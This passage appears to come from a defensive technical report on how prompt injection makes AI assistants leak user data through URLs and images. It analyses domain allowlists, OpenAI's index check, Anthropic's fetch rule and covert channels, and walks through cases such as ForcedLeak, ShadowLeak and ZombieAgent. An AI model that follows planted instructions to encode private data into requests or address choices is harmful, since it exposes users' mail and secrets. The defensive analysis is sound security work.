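Chen, Gorbaty and colleagues named the problem of shared hosts in *Self-Exfiltration* (2012). Van Acker and colleagues summarise self-exfiltration as an attack in which the attacker sends stolen data to a site that the browser's policy permits and collects it there later. Their example is web analytics services, which count a website's visitors. Many websites use these services, so many policies permit them. The attacker opens an account with the same service and makes the victim's browser send the data to that account. The attacker doesn't need to break into the analytics company, because it delivers the data to the account holder as usual.

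Thieves also upload stolen files to shared services in attacks that don't involve a browser policy. MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Web Service*, part of a public catalogue of attack techniques, lists hacking groups that use Dropbox, MEGA and similar sites this way. The operators of the HAMMERTOSS malware create cloud storage accounts for it to fill, then retrieve the files. A companion entry on code repositories, MITRE ATT&CK's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020), adds that a popular service helps hide the theft if computers on the victim's network already use it. These cases show that a well-known domain is not necessarily a safe recipient, although the attacker already had a program running on the victim's network, which is a much stronger position than having planted text in an email.

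The leak from Superhuman's email assistant was a case of self-exfiltration, because anyone with an account can use a service on the approved Google domain to collect text from other people. Willison (2026) points out that an image request is supposed only to retrieve something, but this service treated it as a submission and stored its contents. PromptArmor found the flaw and, in its tests, extracted the full text of several emails with one reply and parts of more than 40 emails with another. It reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman switched off the affected features the following Monday and deployed its first patch on Tuesday, with patches for related problems continuing until 11 January.

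The developer can fix this by serving the product's images from a host that no other customer uses. Some storage providers give each customer a separate host name, so the developer can list only the company's own. Others put all customers on one host and separate them by path. A CSP cannot reliably allow one customer's path and block the others, because browsers ignore the paths listed in a CSP after a redirect, so a company using such a provider should move its images elsewhere.

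### The confused deputy

An attacker must be a customer of a shared host to collect data from it, but needs no account on a host that forwards requests, or makes new ones, for anyone who asks. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it has legitimate authority that an outsider gets it to use for the outsider's own purpose. David C adapted this older term to "confusable deputy" for a language model that planted text can mislead.

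In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy explains the idea with a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. The directory also contained the billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, which covered the directory, and let the compiler overwrite the records.

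Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse every file in another directory, because users sometimes have good reason to write their output there. A rule that protects the billing file leaves other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have to update it for each new one. He argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, and no way to specify which one applied to a particular file. Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two, but some programs turned out to need more than two sources of authority.

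He prefers to fix this with a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it, so the compiler would not need to check names.

GNU's *confused deputy* explains that the problem can arise when designation, the choice of what to act on, is separate from authorisation. A domain allowlist separates them because the company authorises a host, but the model chooses the complete address, which an attacker may have dictated. The browser then makes the request because the company approved the host.

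### Hosts that forward requests

Many websites have a page that forwards visitors to an address contained in the request, for instance to return them to where they were before they logged in. A page that accepts any address is called an open redirect. Open redirects are mainly a danger to products without a CSP, because a browser that enforces one also checks the host it is redirected to.

The website's owner can fix the redirect by accepting only destinations on a fixed list. Each request then contains a short code, such as `help`, and the server looks up the matching address. A site that has to forward visitors to arbitrary addresses, such as a newsletter service, can put the forwarding page on a separate host name that nobody needs to approve for images.

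AI companies' own sites can have this weakness too. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* reported three flaws in Anthropic's Claude platform in 2026, including an open redirect. The redirect was not used to get data past an image allowlist, so the report shows only that such redirects exist on reputable domains. Anthropic had fixed one of the three flaws, a prompt injection, by the time the report came out. According to TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*, it was still working on the other two. Expert Insights' *Claude Desktop Flaw Let A Single Link Steal Data And Run Code* describes a later fix for a different flaw, so it does not show that Anthropic has fixed the redirect.

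### Hosts that fetch other addresses

Some services fetch an outside address they are given, for example to resize a picture, preview a link or translate a page. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both got past Microsoft's CSP through such a service, because a browser cannot block a fetch made by a server.

Such a service is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. It can contact any server on the internet, but its operator intends it to fetch only the pages and pictures that the company's products need. An ordinary request contains nothing that distinguishes the addresses of those pages and pictures from one that an attacker supplied.

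PromptArmor advises companies to make sure their image delivery service can't act as an open redirect, which would bypass the CSP. The advice should also cover fetching.

The simplest repair is to give the service its own list of destinations. If it has to handle pictures from many places, the company can require a signature. Its code takes the picture's address *u* and a secret key *k* and computes

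*s* = MAC(*k*, *u*)

where MAC stands for message authentication code, a short value that nobody can feasibly compute without the key. The request contains both *u* and *s*. The service repeats the calculation and fetches the picture only if it gets the same result. The model does not have the key, so it cannot produce a valid signature for an address it has made up.

A signature has the main property of Hardy's capability, since it both identifies one picture and authorises the service to fetch it. But the protection disappears if the company's code signs every image address in the model's reply, because an attacker's address then gets a valid signature too. The code should sign only addresses that the model had no part in choosing.

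### Entries that cover too much

A wildcard entry such as `*.cdn.example` covers subdomains that nobody has created yet. If the provider gives each customer a subdomain, the entry approves all of them, including any that an attacker gets by signing up. A wildcard over the company's own domain is less dangerous, but it may include test servers, a support forum and a site run by an outside agency. Any of these may forward requests or fetch addresses.

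Developers can fix this by listing exact host names. If a wildcard is unavoidable, they can at least check it against the Public Suffix List, which browsers use to recognise domain endings that unrelated people share. The list includes public endings such as `co.uk` and the customer domains of many hosting companies. A wildcard directly over one of these endings is never safe. Hosting companies decide for themselves whether to add their domains, so a wildcard over an unlisted domain may still be unsafe.

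Even a list of exact names can let in other domains if the program compares names badly. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, could contact a list of trusted domains without asking the user. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6486* explains that the program tested only whether an address started with a trusted name. Whoever registers a domain can put anything in front of it, including someone else's name, so an attacker's domain could pass the test. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.0.111, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), and the automatic updater delivered the fix to most users.

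A correct program extracts the host from the address using the browser's rules, then compares the whole name. For a wildcard, it compares the end of the name and checks that the match begins at a dot. Otherwise, an entry meant for subdomains of `cdn.example` would also match `othercdn.example`, which may belong to someone else.

### Entries whose owner has changed

A domain registration lasts for a fixed term, and anyone can buy the name if its owner does not renew it. An `https` address does not protect against this, because the new owner can obtain a valid certificate. The certificate proves that the server's operator controls the name now, but that operator may not be the company the developer meant to approve.

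Roth and colleagues found expired domains in the policies of ordinary websites. In 2025, the security company Noma found one still on the list of permitted hosts in the policy for Salesforce's Agentforce, which lets businesses run AI agents on their customer records. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that anyone could have bought the domain for $5. Noma planted instructions in a form for prospective customers, and an Agentforce agent that processed the form put customer data into an image address on that domain. The data at risk from this flaw, which Noma called ForcedLeak, included contact details, internal communications and information about planned sales.

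According to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*, Salesforce learned of the flaw on 28 July 2025 and deployed its main fix on 8 September, and the flaw became public on 25 September. To fix it, Salesforce took back control of the expired domain and began to enforce a list of trusted addresses for anything its agents send out (The Hacker News, 2025).

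Recovering the expired domain closed this leak but doesn't prevent another if a different approved domain expires. The enforced list is a broader fix because it also covers links and requests that a browser's image rule does not. But it is still an allowlist, and ForcedLeak worked because an allowlist entry was out of date, so its value depends on whether Salesforce keeps reviewing the entries.

A company can record why each domain is on its approved list, which employee is responsible for it and when to review it. It should delete entries that no product uses, renew its own domains automatically and monitor the registrations of the others. Control can also change without a registration expiring. A company may point a subdomain at a rented cloud service, then cancel the service and forget to delete the subdomain. Some providers then let another customer claim the abandoned name and receive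 its requests, even though the company still owns the domain. To find these cases, the company has to check where each subdomain points.

### Auditing a list of five

Four questions about each approved host cover all of these failures: who can read the requests it receives, whether it can forward them, whether it can fetch other addresses, and who will control it next year. The table applies these questions to the allowlist of a fictional company whose assistant displays images.

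| Entry | Who can read requests? | Can it forward? | Can it fetch? | Who controls it next year? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `img.assistant.example`, the company's stored pictures | The company | No | No | The company | Keep |
| `storage.cloud.example`, storage that many customers share | The provider, and each customer for its own files | No | No | The provider | Move the pictures and remove the entry |
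| `www.partner.example`, a partner's main website | The partner | Yes, from its login page | No | The partner | Replace with a host that only serves pictures |
| `resize.assistant.example`, the company's resizing service | The company | No | Yes, any address | The company | Suspend until it requires signatures |
| `*.summer-sale.example`, an old advertising campaign | An agency, and whoever runs each subdomain | Unknown | Unknown | Nobody has arranged to renew it | Remove |

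Only the first entry passes as it stands. The resizing service fails even though the company owns it, so checking only for ownership would have wrongly approved it. The partner is honest and keeps its logs private, but its website is still unsafe because of one page that its developers probably consider harmless.

Probably no single person at the company knows all the answers. The storage provider's documentation should explain whether customers can see logs of requests for their files. The partner's developers know what their login page does, and the public registration record shows when the campaign's domain expires. The company should treat "unknown" as "yes", because an attacker has time to find out and needs only one bad entry.

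Audits of approved domains also go out of date at different rates. A partner's main website may change every week, and a new feature can add a redirect without anyone telling the assistant's developers. A host that only returns stored pictures rarely needs to change, so an audit of it stays valid for longer. The company needs to repeat the audit in either case. It also needs to limit who can read the logs of the hosts it keeps on the approved list, because a successful injection can still put a user's private text into those logs, where employees or contractors may see it.

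### The case against domain lists

OpenAI gives two reasons why a list of trusted sites is not enough for an assistant that opens links. First, many legitimate sites have redirects, so a check of only the first domain may let a request through to an attacker's server. Second, people use far more than a handful of well-known sites, so a strict list would produce frequent warnings about harmless pages. Users would learn to click through all warnings without reading them, including the justified ones.

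The objection that approved domains can redirect elsewhere is easy to answer, because a program can check every address in the chain, as browsers do under a CSP. Shared hosts and fetching services are a stronger objection. The Superhuman leak sent data directly to an approved domain, with no redirect, so checking redirects would not have stopped it.

OpenAI's point about warnings is harder to answer, but it applies to assistants that browse the open web. A mail assistant that displays only its own icons and charts needs one or two image hosts. It can replace any other picture with its description, so users don't see warnings they might get used to.

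A short list of single-purpose hosts is well worth having for a product like that. With the list, an attacker has to find a fault in one of two hosts that only return stored pictures, instead of using any server, which can be rented for a few dollars. GitHub's 2024 fix for Copilot Chat was a restriction of this type. trackr.live similarly argues for putting the security boundary at the outgoing request, because a company can list the few hosts that its product needs to contact, but not every instruction that an attacker might plant.

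A longer list is more likely to contain an unsafe host. If, for illustration, each entry had a 5% chance of being unsafe, independently of the others, a list of *n* entries would contain at least one unsafe host with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 10% for two entries, 46% for 12 (the median number in the script lists that Weichselbaum and colleagues studied), and over 99% for 100. Real entries differ widely in risk, and a careful audit lowers the risk of each, but nobody can audit the thousands of sites that a browsing assistant's users might want to open.

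## Approving exact addresses instead of domains

A domain list would let the model write anything after the host name, even if a company could audit every site. Some companies therefore approve complete addresses. Their programs test whether the model could have composed the address from the user's data, rather than whether the site is trustworthy.

Suppose a public web page displays the first of these two pictures, and planted instructions make the model request the second:

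```
https://pictures.example/holiday/beach.png
https://pictures.example/holiday/beach.png?note=PRIVATE-TEXT
```

A domain list treats two addresses on `pictures.example` the same, even if one was on the web before the conversation began and the other did not exist until the model wrote it. An exact-address check approves the first and blocks the second. It would do the same if an attacker owned `pictures.example`, since the first address contains nothing about the user. The company therefore no longer needs to know who can read the server's logs or whether the server forwards requests.

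OpenAI and Anthropic have both built checks that approve exact addresses instead of domains. OpenAI's tests whether an address was already public, and Anthropic's tests how the address got into the conversation.

### OpenAI's index check

OpenAI reasons that an address is much less likely to contain a user's private data if it was already public, independently of any user's conversation. Its check has four steps.

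1. A crawler, a program that scans public web pages as a search engine does, records the addresses it finds. It has no access to conversations, accounts or personal data.
2. When ChatGPT is about to open a page or load an image automatically, OpenAI's software looks for the address in this record.
3. If the address is there, ChatGPT loads it.
4. If it is not, the software treats the address as unverified. It either tells the agent to try a different website or shows the user a warning and waits for a decision.

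In 2023, Rehberger guessed that OpenAI's first countermeasure might look addresses up in Bing's index. OpenAI turned out to use its own index. Embrace The Red adds an exception that OpenAI's post doesn't mention. As Rehberger understands it, if the user enters an address in a message, ChatGPT accepts that address for the rest of the chat. This is reasonable if the user typed the address, but less so if they pasted a passage from a website without reading it, as in the attack that Samoilenko described.

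The check depends on the crawler finding addresses independently. If the company also indexed every address that ChatGPT requested, an address containing private text would fail the check the first time but pass the next, because the first request would have added it to the index. The company therefore has to keep out of the index any address that it knows only from chats, browsing histories or its own server logs.

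A matching address can still contain personal information, such as the owner's name in the address of a public profile page. But the request sends the server only text that was already on the public web. The server can still learn which public address ChatGPT chose, and an attacker can use that choice to leak some information. OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in a companion paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, according to Embrace The Red.

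OpenAI limits its stated guarantee to preventing the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the address itself. It does not promise that an approved page is truthful or free of planted instructions. An attacker can put such instructions on an ordinary public page, and the crawler will record its address like any other.

### Matches and redirects

OpenAI's post does not define a match, but two addresses can safely count as the same only if they produce the same request. Capitalization in the host name can differ, because browsers convert it to lower case, and so can the fragment, which browsers do not send. The path and query have to match character for character, including parts of the query that rarely affect the page, such as the labels that newsletters add to count visitors. The server receives those labels, so if the check ignored them, the model could put private text in them.

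A company can guard against mistakes in the comparison by requesting the recorded address instead of the model's version, so that any undetected difference between the two never reaches the server.

Redirects are less dangerous with an exact-address check than with a domain list. Under a domain list, an attacker can exploit an open redirect on a trusted site by getting the model to write an address that contains both the destination and the private data. An exact-address check blocks that address because the crawler has never recorded it. A recorded address may still redirect to an attacker's server, but the redirecting server can pass on only information it has, and the address it received contained no private text.

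The user's own browser is a partial exception. It may send cookies, small pieces of data that let a website recognise a logged-in user, and the website could then put the user's name into the address it redirects to. Repeating the check at every redirect would cover this case, but OpenAI's post does not explain what its check does after a redirect.

### From ShadowLeak to the index check

OpenAI tightened its rule over about six months, while the security company Radware reported two flaws in ChatGPT. Radware (2025) reported the first, ShadowLeak, on 18 June 2025. It affected Deep Research, an agent that carries out long research tasks and can read a user's email. The agent would open addresses that the model had composed, so instructions planted in an email could make it send out data from the inbox.

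Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, and the data leaked from there, so no CSP could have blocked it. Radware also points out that a business customer would have found no trace of the leak on its own network.

OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that it had fixed the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that, under the new rule, ChatGPT would open an address only exactly as provided and would not add anything to it, even when explicitly told to. Embrace The Red says OpenAI improved its address check around August 2025, which fits this account. Those improvements also stopped bypasses that Rehberger had presented at a security conference in 2024.

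The ban on altering addresses blocks the second picture in the example above, because no page or message contained that address. But the ban applies the same way no matter who provides an address, so the sender of a hostile email can provide one as easily as the user can.

Zvika Babo of Radware reported the second flaw, ZombieAgent, later in September. An attacker could supply several addresses and have ChatGPT convey private data through its choice among them. The ban had assumed that an unaltered address could not carry such data. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, and Radware made it public on 8 January 2026.

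Radware's announcement (2026) does not describe the December fix. OpenAI published its explanation of the index check on 28 January, without mentioning either flaw. OpenAI may have fixed ZombieAgent by applying the index check more widely, but this is an inference from the timing. Unlike the ban, the index check covers addresses that exist only in an attacker's email. Such an address is not in the public record, so ChatGPT treats it as unverified even when the model copies it exactly.

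Embrace The Red calls the check a significant improvement that makes attacks more complex but does not solve the problem. Radware's announcement also describes uses of ZombieAgent that an address check alone cannot prevent. Planted instructions could enter ChatGPT's long-term memory and take effect in later conversations, or make ChatGPT pass the attack on to the user's contacts. The check limits what such instructions can send out through a web request but does not remove them from memory.

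### Anthropic's fetch rule

Anthropic offers developers a tool that lets its model, Claude, retrieve the text of web pages and PDF files. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, the documentation for developers, explains that Claude may not construct addresses. The tool accepts an address only if it has already appeared in certain parts of the conversation. Until a change in 2026, these were:

- the user's messages
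- the results of tools that the developer's own program runs
- the results of earlier web searches and fetches

The tool refuses any address that Claude makes up. It also refuses addresses from the output of code that Claude runs on Anthropic's servers. This restriction is necessary because code can add private text to an address as easily as the model can.

A rule based on where an address came from needs no crawler, because the program only has to compare the requested address with those in the permitted parts of the conversation. It can therefore accept a page that went online a minute ago, or a private document whose address the user has pasted into the chat.

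The tool guarantees that Claude did not compose the address. This stops the most common form of the attack, in which the model adds private data to an address. But it does not establish that the user wanted to visit the page or that the address is independent of the user's data. Willison (2025) objected when the tool came out that "user messages" may contain text from other people. To a developer, a user message is whatever the application sends to the model in the user's name, and many applications insert emails or documents into it. The tool then treats an address in that text as if the user had typed it.

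A developer can reduce this problem by passing outside text to the model separately from the user's words and accepting only addresses that appear in the user's words. Anthropic's rule would still accept addresses from the developer's own tools, such as one that reads the inbox, so the developer would need to add a stricter check that runs before the fetch tool.

In 2026, Ayush Paul found a different gap in the rule, which treated links on a fetched page as safe. An attacker's website could supply the links, and Claude's choice among them could reveal the user's data. Willison (2026) reports that Paul's test extracted a user's name, home city and employer from Claude, which can draw on memories of earlier chats. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it did not pay him a reward. It has since closed the gap by stopping the tool from opening links found on fetched pages.

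Like ZombieAgent, Paul's attack used addresses that the attacker supplied and the model did not alter. Anthropic responded by removing one of the permitted sources of addresses, which is simple to enforce but makes the tool less useful. For example, Claude can no longer use the tool to follow a link from a manual's contents page to a chapter unless a search returns the chapter's address or the user provides it.

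Anthropic's documentation includes several limits that reduce the damage if an address does get through:

- **Length:** The tool rejects addresses of more than 250 characters. This caps the text that one request can carry, but it also blocks some long, legitimate addresses.
- **Number of requests:** A developer can set a maximum number of fetches. There was no default maximum in the version of the documentation that preceded the 2026 fix.
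- **Domains:** A developer can add a domain list. Each entry automatically covers all subdomains, whereas a CSP needs a wildcard for that, so a developer who copies a careful list from a CSP may approve more hosts than intended. Anthropic also warns that letters from different alphabets can look identical, which makes a false domain name hard to spot in a list.

Anthropic warns that some risk remains even with these limits. It advises developers to use the tool only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data. It also notes that a website may keep any data in an address, even if the developer has an agreement that Anthropic will retain nothing.

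### The same addresses under each rule

The table compares a domain list with the two exact-address rules. It shows Anthropic's rule after the 2026 fix and assumes Rehberger is right about addresses the user enters in ChatGPT.

| Address | Domain list | OpenAI's index check | Anthropic's fetch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old article on a small blog, which the model writes from memory | Refuse, unless someone has listed the blog | Load, if the crawler has recorded it | Refuse, until a search returns it |
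| An article that went online a minute ago, which the user pastes into the chat | Refuse, unless someone has listed the site | Load | Load |
| A link on a page that the assistant has just opened | Depends on the host | Load, if the crawler has recorded it | Refuse, unless it also came from a permitted origin |
| A parcel-tracking link in an email | Depends on the host | Warn the user or try another site | Load, if the developer's own tool returned the email |
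| An address on a listed host, to which the model has added private text | Load | Warn the user or try another site | Refuse |

Both exact-address rules stop the last address, which a domain list lets through. They differ most on the parcel-tracking link. Anthropic's rule opens it without interrupting the user, but it would also open a link in a stranger's email, because both addresses have the same origin. OpenAI's check stops the stranger's link if it is not already public, but it also stops the parcel company's link, which contains a number that only the customer should have.

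Applying both rules would give a stronger guarantee, since an address would have to be public and come from a permitted part of the conversation. It would also combine their drawbacks, because the assistant could not open a new page that a search had just found or an old page whose address the model had memorized.

### Warnings and false alarms

An index built by crawling public pages misses new pages the crawler has not yet found and pages behind a login. An index check therefore fails to verify many legitimate addresses, including those of fresh news, shared documents, invoices and calendar invitations. These may be the pages that matter most to someone who uses an assistant to handle email.

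An assistant also has to compose some addresses to do its job. To search a shop's website, it may have to put the user's words into the query, and the web address of a map may contain the user's street. These requests send the user's data to an outside company, but the user may want that. An index check can show that an address is new but not whether the user agreed to share the data in it, so OpenAI sometimes lets the user decide.

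OpenAI warns users that the link is unverified and may share data from the conversation with another site. The warning, titled "Check this link is safe", shows the address and lets the user copy or open it. OpenAI advises users who notice something odd to avoid the link and ask ChatGPT for another source or a summary.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls this protection Safe Url and describes it more ambitiously. Safe Url detects when a request would send information the assistant learned in the conversation to a third party, and either shows the user that information or blocks the request. An index lookup alone cannot do this, because a miss shows only that the crawler has no record of the address, and most misses may be harmless.

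OpenAI applies Safe Url to page visits and bookmarks in Atlas, its browser, and to searches and page visits in Deep Research, but a check like this protects only the parts of a product whose developers use it. The company says that in most attacks it knows of, the model's safety training makes it refuse before the address check matters. Training is not enough, however, as one 2025 attack that OpenAI describes worked half the time in testing.

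Better training makes justified warnings rarer. Suppose that 2% of an assistant's requests fail the index check for harmless reasons and that one request in a million is part of an attack. A million requests would then produce about 20,000 false warnings and at most one justified warning. If OpenAI's software handled half of the failed requests by sending the agent to another website, users would still see about 10,000 false warnings. OpenAI's argument against strict domain lists, that frequent warnings train people to click through them, also applies here. OpenAI doesn't report in either post how often addresses fail the check or how often users open them anyway, so we can't judge how serious this problem is.

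Even a careful user may not recognise an attack from the address. Private text is easy to spot if the model copies it into the query unchanged, but the model can also encode it as a string of letters and numbers. Many legitimate addresses contain similar strings, for instance to identify a document. As OpenAI promises, the warning interrupts a leak that would otherwise happen without the user noticing, but if the user then opens the link, the data is still sent.

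Sending the agent to another website avoids this difficulty because the user has nothing to judge. This works well when several sites have the same information, such as a museum's opening hours, but fails when the user needs a particular document. It may also make an answer worse without the user knowing that the agent skipped a source.

Such checks can also cause problems for website owners. *OpenAI's Aura Safety Check Can Block Your Site From ChatGPT Browsing* (Taylor, 2026) describes Aura, a separate OpenAI check that can stop ChatGPT's agents from opening a website, and advises affected owners to collect logs and test results to support a request for review. Because Aura rates whole sites, a mistake can block every page on a site. A gap in an address index affects only the pages that the crawler has missed, but a new or rarely visited site may have many of these, and its owner may have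 no easy way to identify them.

Anthropic's rule makes the tool refuse an address from a disallowed source instead of showing a warning that the user could click through. The user can override the refusal by pasting the address into the chat, which takes more effort than pressing a button and gives the user a reason to look at the address first.

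## How much can leak through permitted addresses

Even with a perfect exact-address check, the model can still choose which approved address to load, and that choice can depend on the user's data. Suppose an attacker's website has two public pages, both in OpenAI's index. Planted text could make the assistant open one page if the user's inbox contains a job offer and the other if it doesn't. The attacker could then check the site's log to learn whether there was an offer, even though neither address contains a word from the inbox. Security engineers call this a covert channel. ZombieAgent and Ayush Paul's attack on Claude both leaked data this way.

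### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data without the program leaking that data to the program's owner. His examples of leaks range from writing a file in the owner's directory to varying how heavily the program uses the computer, which another program can measure.

Of Lampson's examples, the bill is the closest to an approved web address. The program's owner has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in it. Lampson estimated that restricting the bill's form would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would take much more. An exact-address check is a similar restriction, because it fixes what each request can contain but not which request the model makes. Lampson classed the bill as a legitimate channel and reserved "covert channel"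 for things not meant to carry information, such as the load on the computer, but later writers use the term more broadly.

Lampson's general solution, masking, is to let the customer determine everything that goes into a channel, so that nothing in it depends on the program. The operating system would enforce this, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. He warned that this could add a lot of overhead. A customer who can accept some leakage can reduce the overhead by only limiting how much information the channel can carry. Steven Lipner's 1975 reply concluded, according to lecture slides from Purdue University, that closing covert channels altogether would slow a system unreasonably.

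### Counting the bits

A company that takes the cheaper option needs to know how much its safeguards let through. The usual unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Since *n* answers can distinguish 2ⁿ possibilities, it takes log₂ *N* bits to distinguish *N*. Someone who sees the assistant load one of *N* addresses therefore learns at most log₂ *N* bits. Embrace The Red uses the example of 36 addresses (the number of letters and digits combined), which gives log₂ 36, or about 5.17 bits per request.

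*N* counts only the addresses that a particular observer can tell apart. A website's owner sees only the requests to that site. Someone monitoring the user's encrypted connection can usually work out the host but not the path, so 36 pages on one host look the same to them. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, points out that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message. Counting "no request" as another possibility raises *N* from 36 to 37 and the limit to 5.21 bits.

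The table compares this limit with the size of some secrets.

| Secret | Size in bits | Fewest requests needed if *N* = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the user has a job offer | 1 | 1 |
| A six-digit login code | 19.9 | 4 |
| A 128-bit encryption key | 128 | 25 |
| A page of 3,000 random letters and digits | About 15,500 | 3,000 |

A page of ordinary English takes fewer bits than the random page, because much of it is predictable, but it still takes thousands.

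A limit on the rate of leakage can therefore protect a mailbox but not a login code. For this reason, Moskowitz and Kang argue in *Covert Channels* that a channel's capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information, is not enough to judge the danger, and they propose an additional measure for short messages. *A Survey and Taxonomy* similarly separates systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information leaks from systems that fail only if information leaks continuously at a high enough rate.

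### Six requests

Suppose a company lets its assistant load six of the 36 addresses in one session. The number of different things an observer could see depends on the rules:

- **Repeats permitted:** 36⁶, about 2.18 billion sequences, or 31.0 bits.
- **No repeats:** 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 × 31, about 1.40 billion sequences, or 30.4 bits.
- **No repeats, and the observer can't see the order:** 1,947,792 sets of six addresses, or 20.9 bits.

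A six-digit code has a million possible values, so it fits within all three limits. The ban on repeats reduces the limit by only 0.6 bits. Hiding the order reduces it by another 9.5 bits, because six requests can arrive in 720 orders, but that still isn't enough to protect the code.

Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session, or caching each response for a few minutes, but says some data would probably still leak. Banning repeat visits helps much more against long leaks than short ones. Without repeats, 36 addresses can carry at most about 140 bits, however many requests the assistant makes, and a page of text needs more than that.

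For short secrets, a low cap on the number of requests does more:

| Cap on requests | Repeats permitted | No repeats | No repeats, order hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 bits | 5.2 bits | 5.2 bits |
| 2 | 10.3 bits | 10.3 bits | 9.3 bits |
| 3 | 15.5 bits | 15.4 bits | 12.8 bits |
| 4 | 20.7 bits | 20.4 bits | 15.8 bits |
| 6 | 31.0 bits | 30.4 bits | 20.9 bits |

With three requests and repeats permitted, an observer can see 36³ = 46,656 different sequences. With one login attempt, the observer can guess only one code for each sequence, so at most 46,656 of the million codes can be guessed correctly, a 4.7% chance. If the login page accepts five attempts, the chance rises to 23%. Without a leak, five attempts would succeed once in 200,000 times. The cap on requests keeps the observer from being certain of the code, but the remaining risk is significant.

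The cap also protects less as *N* grows. With 10,000 distinguishable addresses, each request can carry 13.3 bits, and two requests are enough to leak the code. A company that checks addresses against an index of the whole web doesn't control how many indexed pages an attacker owns, so it can't assume that *N* is 36.

### What agents leak in practice

These limits assume that the model encodes the data perfectly and that the observer makes no mistakes. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how well such channels work with four web-browsing agents. In one experiment, an agent visited a page with four references, one of which suited its task, and the researchers tried to identify that reference from the requests that reached their server. They were right 93.8% of the time when judging by which reference the agent opened, 73.5% by the number of requests,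 67.9% by their order and 58.6% by their timing. Caching distorts the count, parallel requests distort the order, and varying network speeds distort the timing.

Accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers increased the number of references to 16. If the wrong guesses were spread evenly over the other references, a choice among 16 carried on average about 1 bit of a possible 4. A choice among four carried about 1.6 bits of a possible 2.

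A defender shouldn't count on these errors. Lampson noted that information theory provides ways to get a message through a noisy channel reliably, if slowly, as long as the signal isn't zero. The agents in this experiment were also choosing pages that suited the task, and a model that follows a planted instruction exactly may make fewer errors.

Liang and colleagues built a fuller attack that pieced together users' questions from many such choices. On one set of questions, it achieved an F1 score of 0.89. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines how much the observer recovered with how much of that was correct. They tried four defences, including marking outside text as data and checking actions against the user's task. None lowered the score by more than 0.03, because the agents did nothing that looked wrong.

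### Hiding the choice

Liang and colleagues also built a defence that closely resembles Lampson's masking. When the agent opens a page, the program downloads everything the page links to, regardless of what the user asked, and the agent chooses from the stored copies. If the agent later needs something else, the program mixes that request with randomly chosen ones and shuffles the order.

This hides the choice from the websites themselves, and the F1 score fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The observer still recovered 91% of the real topics, but mixed with so many decoys that only 29% of the topics it recovered were correct. The program had to fetch 4.3 to 4.5 times as many pages, and the agents' models took about 1.3 times as long. The researchers tested the defence against the same attack as before. An observer who follows one user over many sessions might do better, because the user's real interests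 would recur, unlike random decoys.

**Caching** saves a response so that the program doesn't have to request it again. If the user's browser does the caching, the site's owner sees the first request for a file but not repeated ones. The owner can normally tell the browser not to store a file, so a company that relies on caching has to enforce caching on its own servers.

A cache that the company fills in advance can hide the first request too. OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts browsing to cached pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, no live request then leaves the network OpenAI controls, so neither the site's owner nor anyone monitoring traffic outside that network sees which page ChatGPT chose. This holds only if the cache is filled independently of users' chats, because fetching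 a missing page on demand would reveal the choice to the site's owner.

With this restriction, search results may be out of date or missing, and ChatGPT may not display images. OpenAI also turns off Deep Research and agent mode. Data could still get out, partly because connected apps remain a possible route.

**Delay** hides timing from the site's owner and anyone monitoring the network. Metere's design for agents that send messages has two versions. One adds a random delay, which reduces the leak in proportion to how long the messages can wait. The other sends messages at fixed intervals, so the gaps between them don't depend on the model, although an empty slot remains visible unless the program fills it with a dummy message. Users wait longer in both versions, and the observer still sees which address the assistant loads. To hide the order of requests as well, the program has to collect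 several and shuffle them. That works for the images in a finished reply, but not for an agent that has to read one page before choosing the next.

**A request cap** doesn't hide requests, but it limits what any observer can learn from them. It also cuts off long research tasks. Willison's 2025 introduction to Anthropic's fetch tool gives an example with a cap of five requests, which permits a leak of 25.8 bits if *N* is 36. A cap on each conversation isn't enough if a planted email can take effect every time the assistant reads the inbox, because the leaks add up across conversations.

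Metere's budget has a similar weakness. It gives each destination an allowance of bits that refills over time, and the program delays or cancels suspicious messages when the allowance runs out. At one bit an hour, a six-digit secret could leak in 20 hours. A login code would have expired by then, but a bank card PIN would still work. An attacker with several destinations would have a separate allowance for each.

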